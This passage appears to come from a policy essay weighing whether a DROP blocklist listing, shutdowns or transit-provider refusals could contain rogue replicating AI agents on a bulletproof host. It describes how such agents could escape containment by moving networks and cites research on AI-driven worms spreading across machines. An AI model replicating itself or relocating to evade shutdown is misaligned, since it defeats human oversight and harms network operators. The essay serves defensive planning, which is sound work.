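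Vermeer concludes that none of the measures he evaluates is likely to work reliably, and that preventing the situation matters most. He leaves out local measures, such as separating parts of a network or cutting power to a data centre, but says they are likely to be critical to a wider strategy. A DROP listing is closer to these local measures. It does far less damage than a shutdown, but investigators must know where the agents are, and it becomes less useful as the agents spread.

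A shutdown needs the cooperation of most of the internet's backbone, and a listing also depends on many independent networks. Refusing to carry one prefix at its source needs only the host's transit providers, so a government that wanted to isolate a network quickly would do better to arrange this with them in advance than to wait for thousands of networks to download a list.

### A quick barrier, or a reason to move

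Blocklists could still be worth using because they already exist and cost very little. DROP is free, and a network that already uses it would apply the new entry without further work. Spamhaus could add the entry within hours, while governments took years to sanction some bulletproof hosts. If the police evidence turned out to be wrong, Spamhaus could remove the entry, and networks that update daily would restore the connection within a day.

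A listing also does not depend on knowing who created the agents. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, which simulated a meeting of senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, attribution emerged as a key need for shaping the international response. But a university needs only the agents' addresses to keep them out of its network, and the listing protects it for as long as the agents keep using those addresses.

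The argument against containment by listing is that the agents would move to other networks. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports an experiment on an isolated network in which AI-driven malware spread from machine to machine. Individual attacks often failed, but other copies kept trying, and the system had no single point of failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once a replicating population is loose, no party has the authority to shut all of it down. Listing one prefix would not stop copies running elsewhere or give anyone that authority.

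A listing could also make the agents harder to find. Police who know where the agents are may be able to watch whom they contact, but a listing gives the agents a reason to leave, and investigators may then have to start again. If the police can seize the servers, they should do so before anyone publishes the prefix.

Displacing the agents can still be useful if they move to an ordinary hosting company, as CISA expects displaced criminals to do. DROP would no longer cover them, but their new host could suspend them within minutes of learning about them. If they moved to another bulletproof host, the listing would have achieved very little.

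On present evidence, a listing is more likely to displace than contain any agent that can run on one or two rented GPUs. It could contain agents that run on a very large model and have nowhere else to run it, but only if the host's transit providers refused to carry the listed prefix before the agents or their host found another way to connect.
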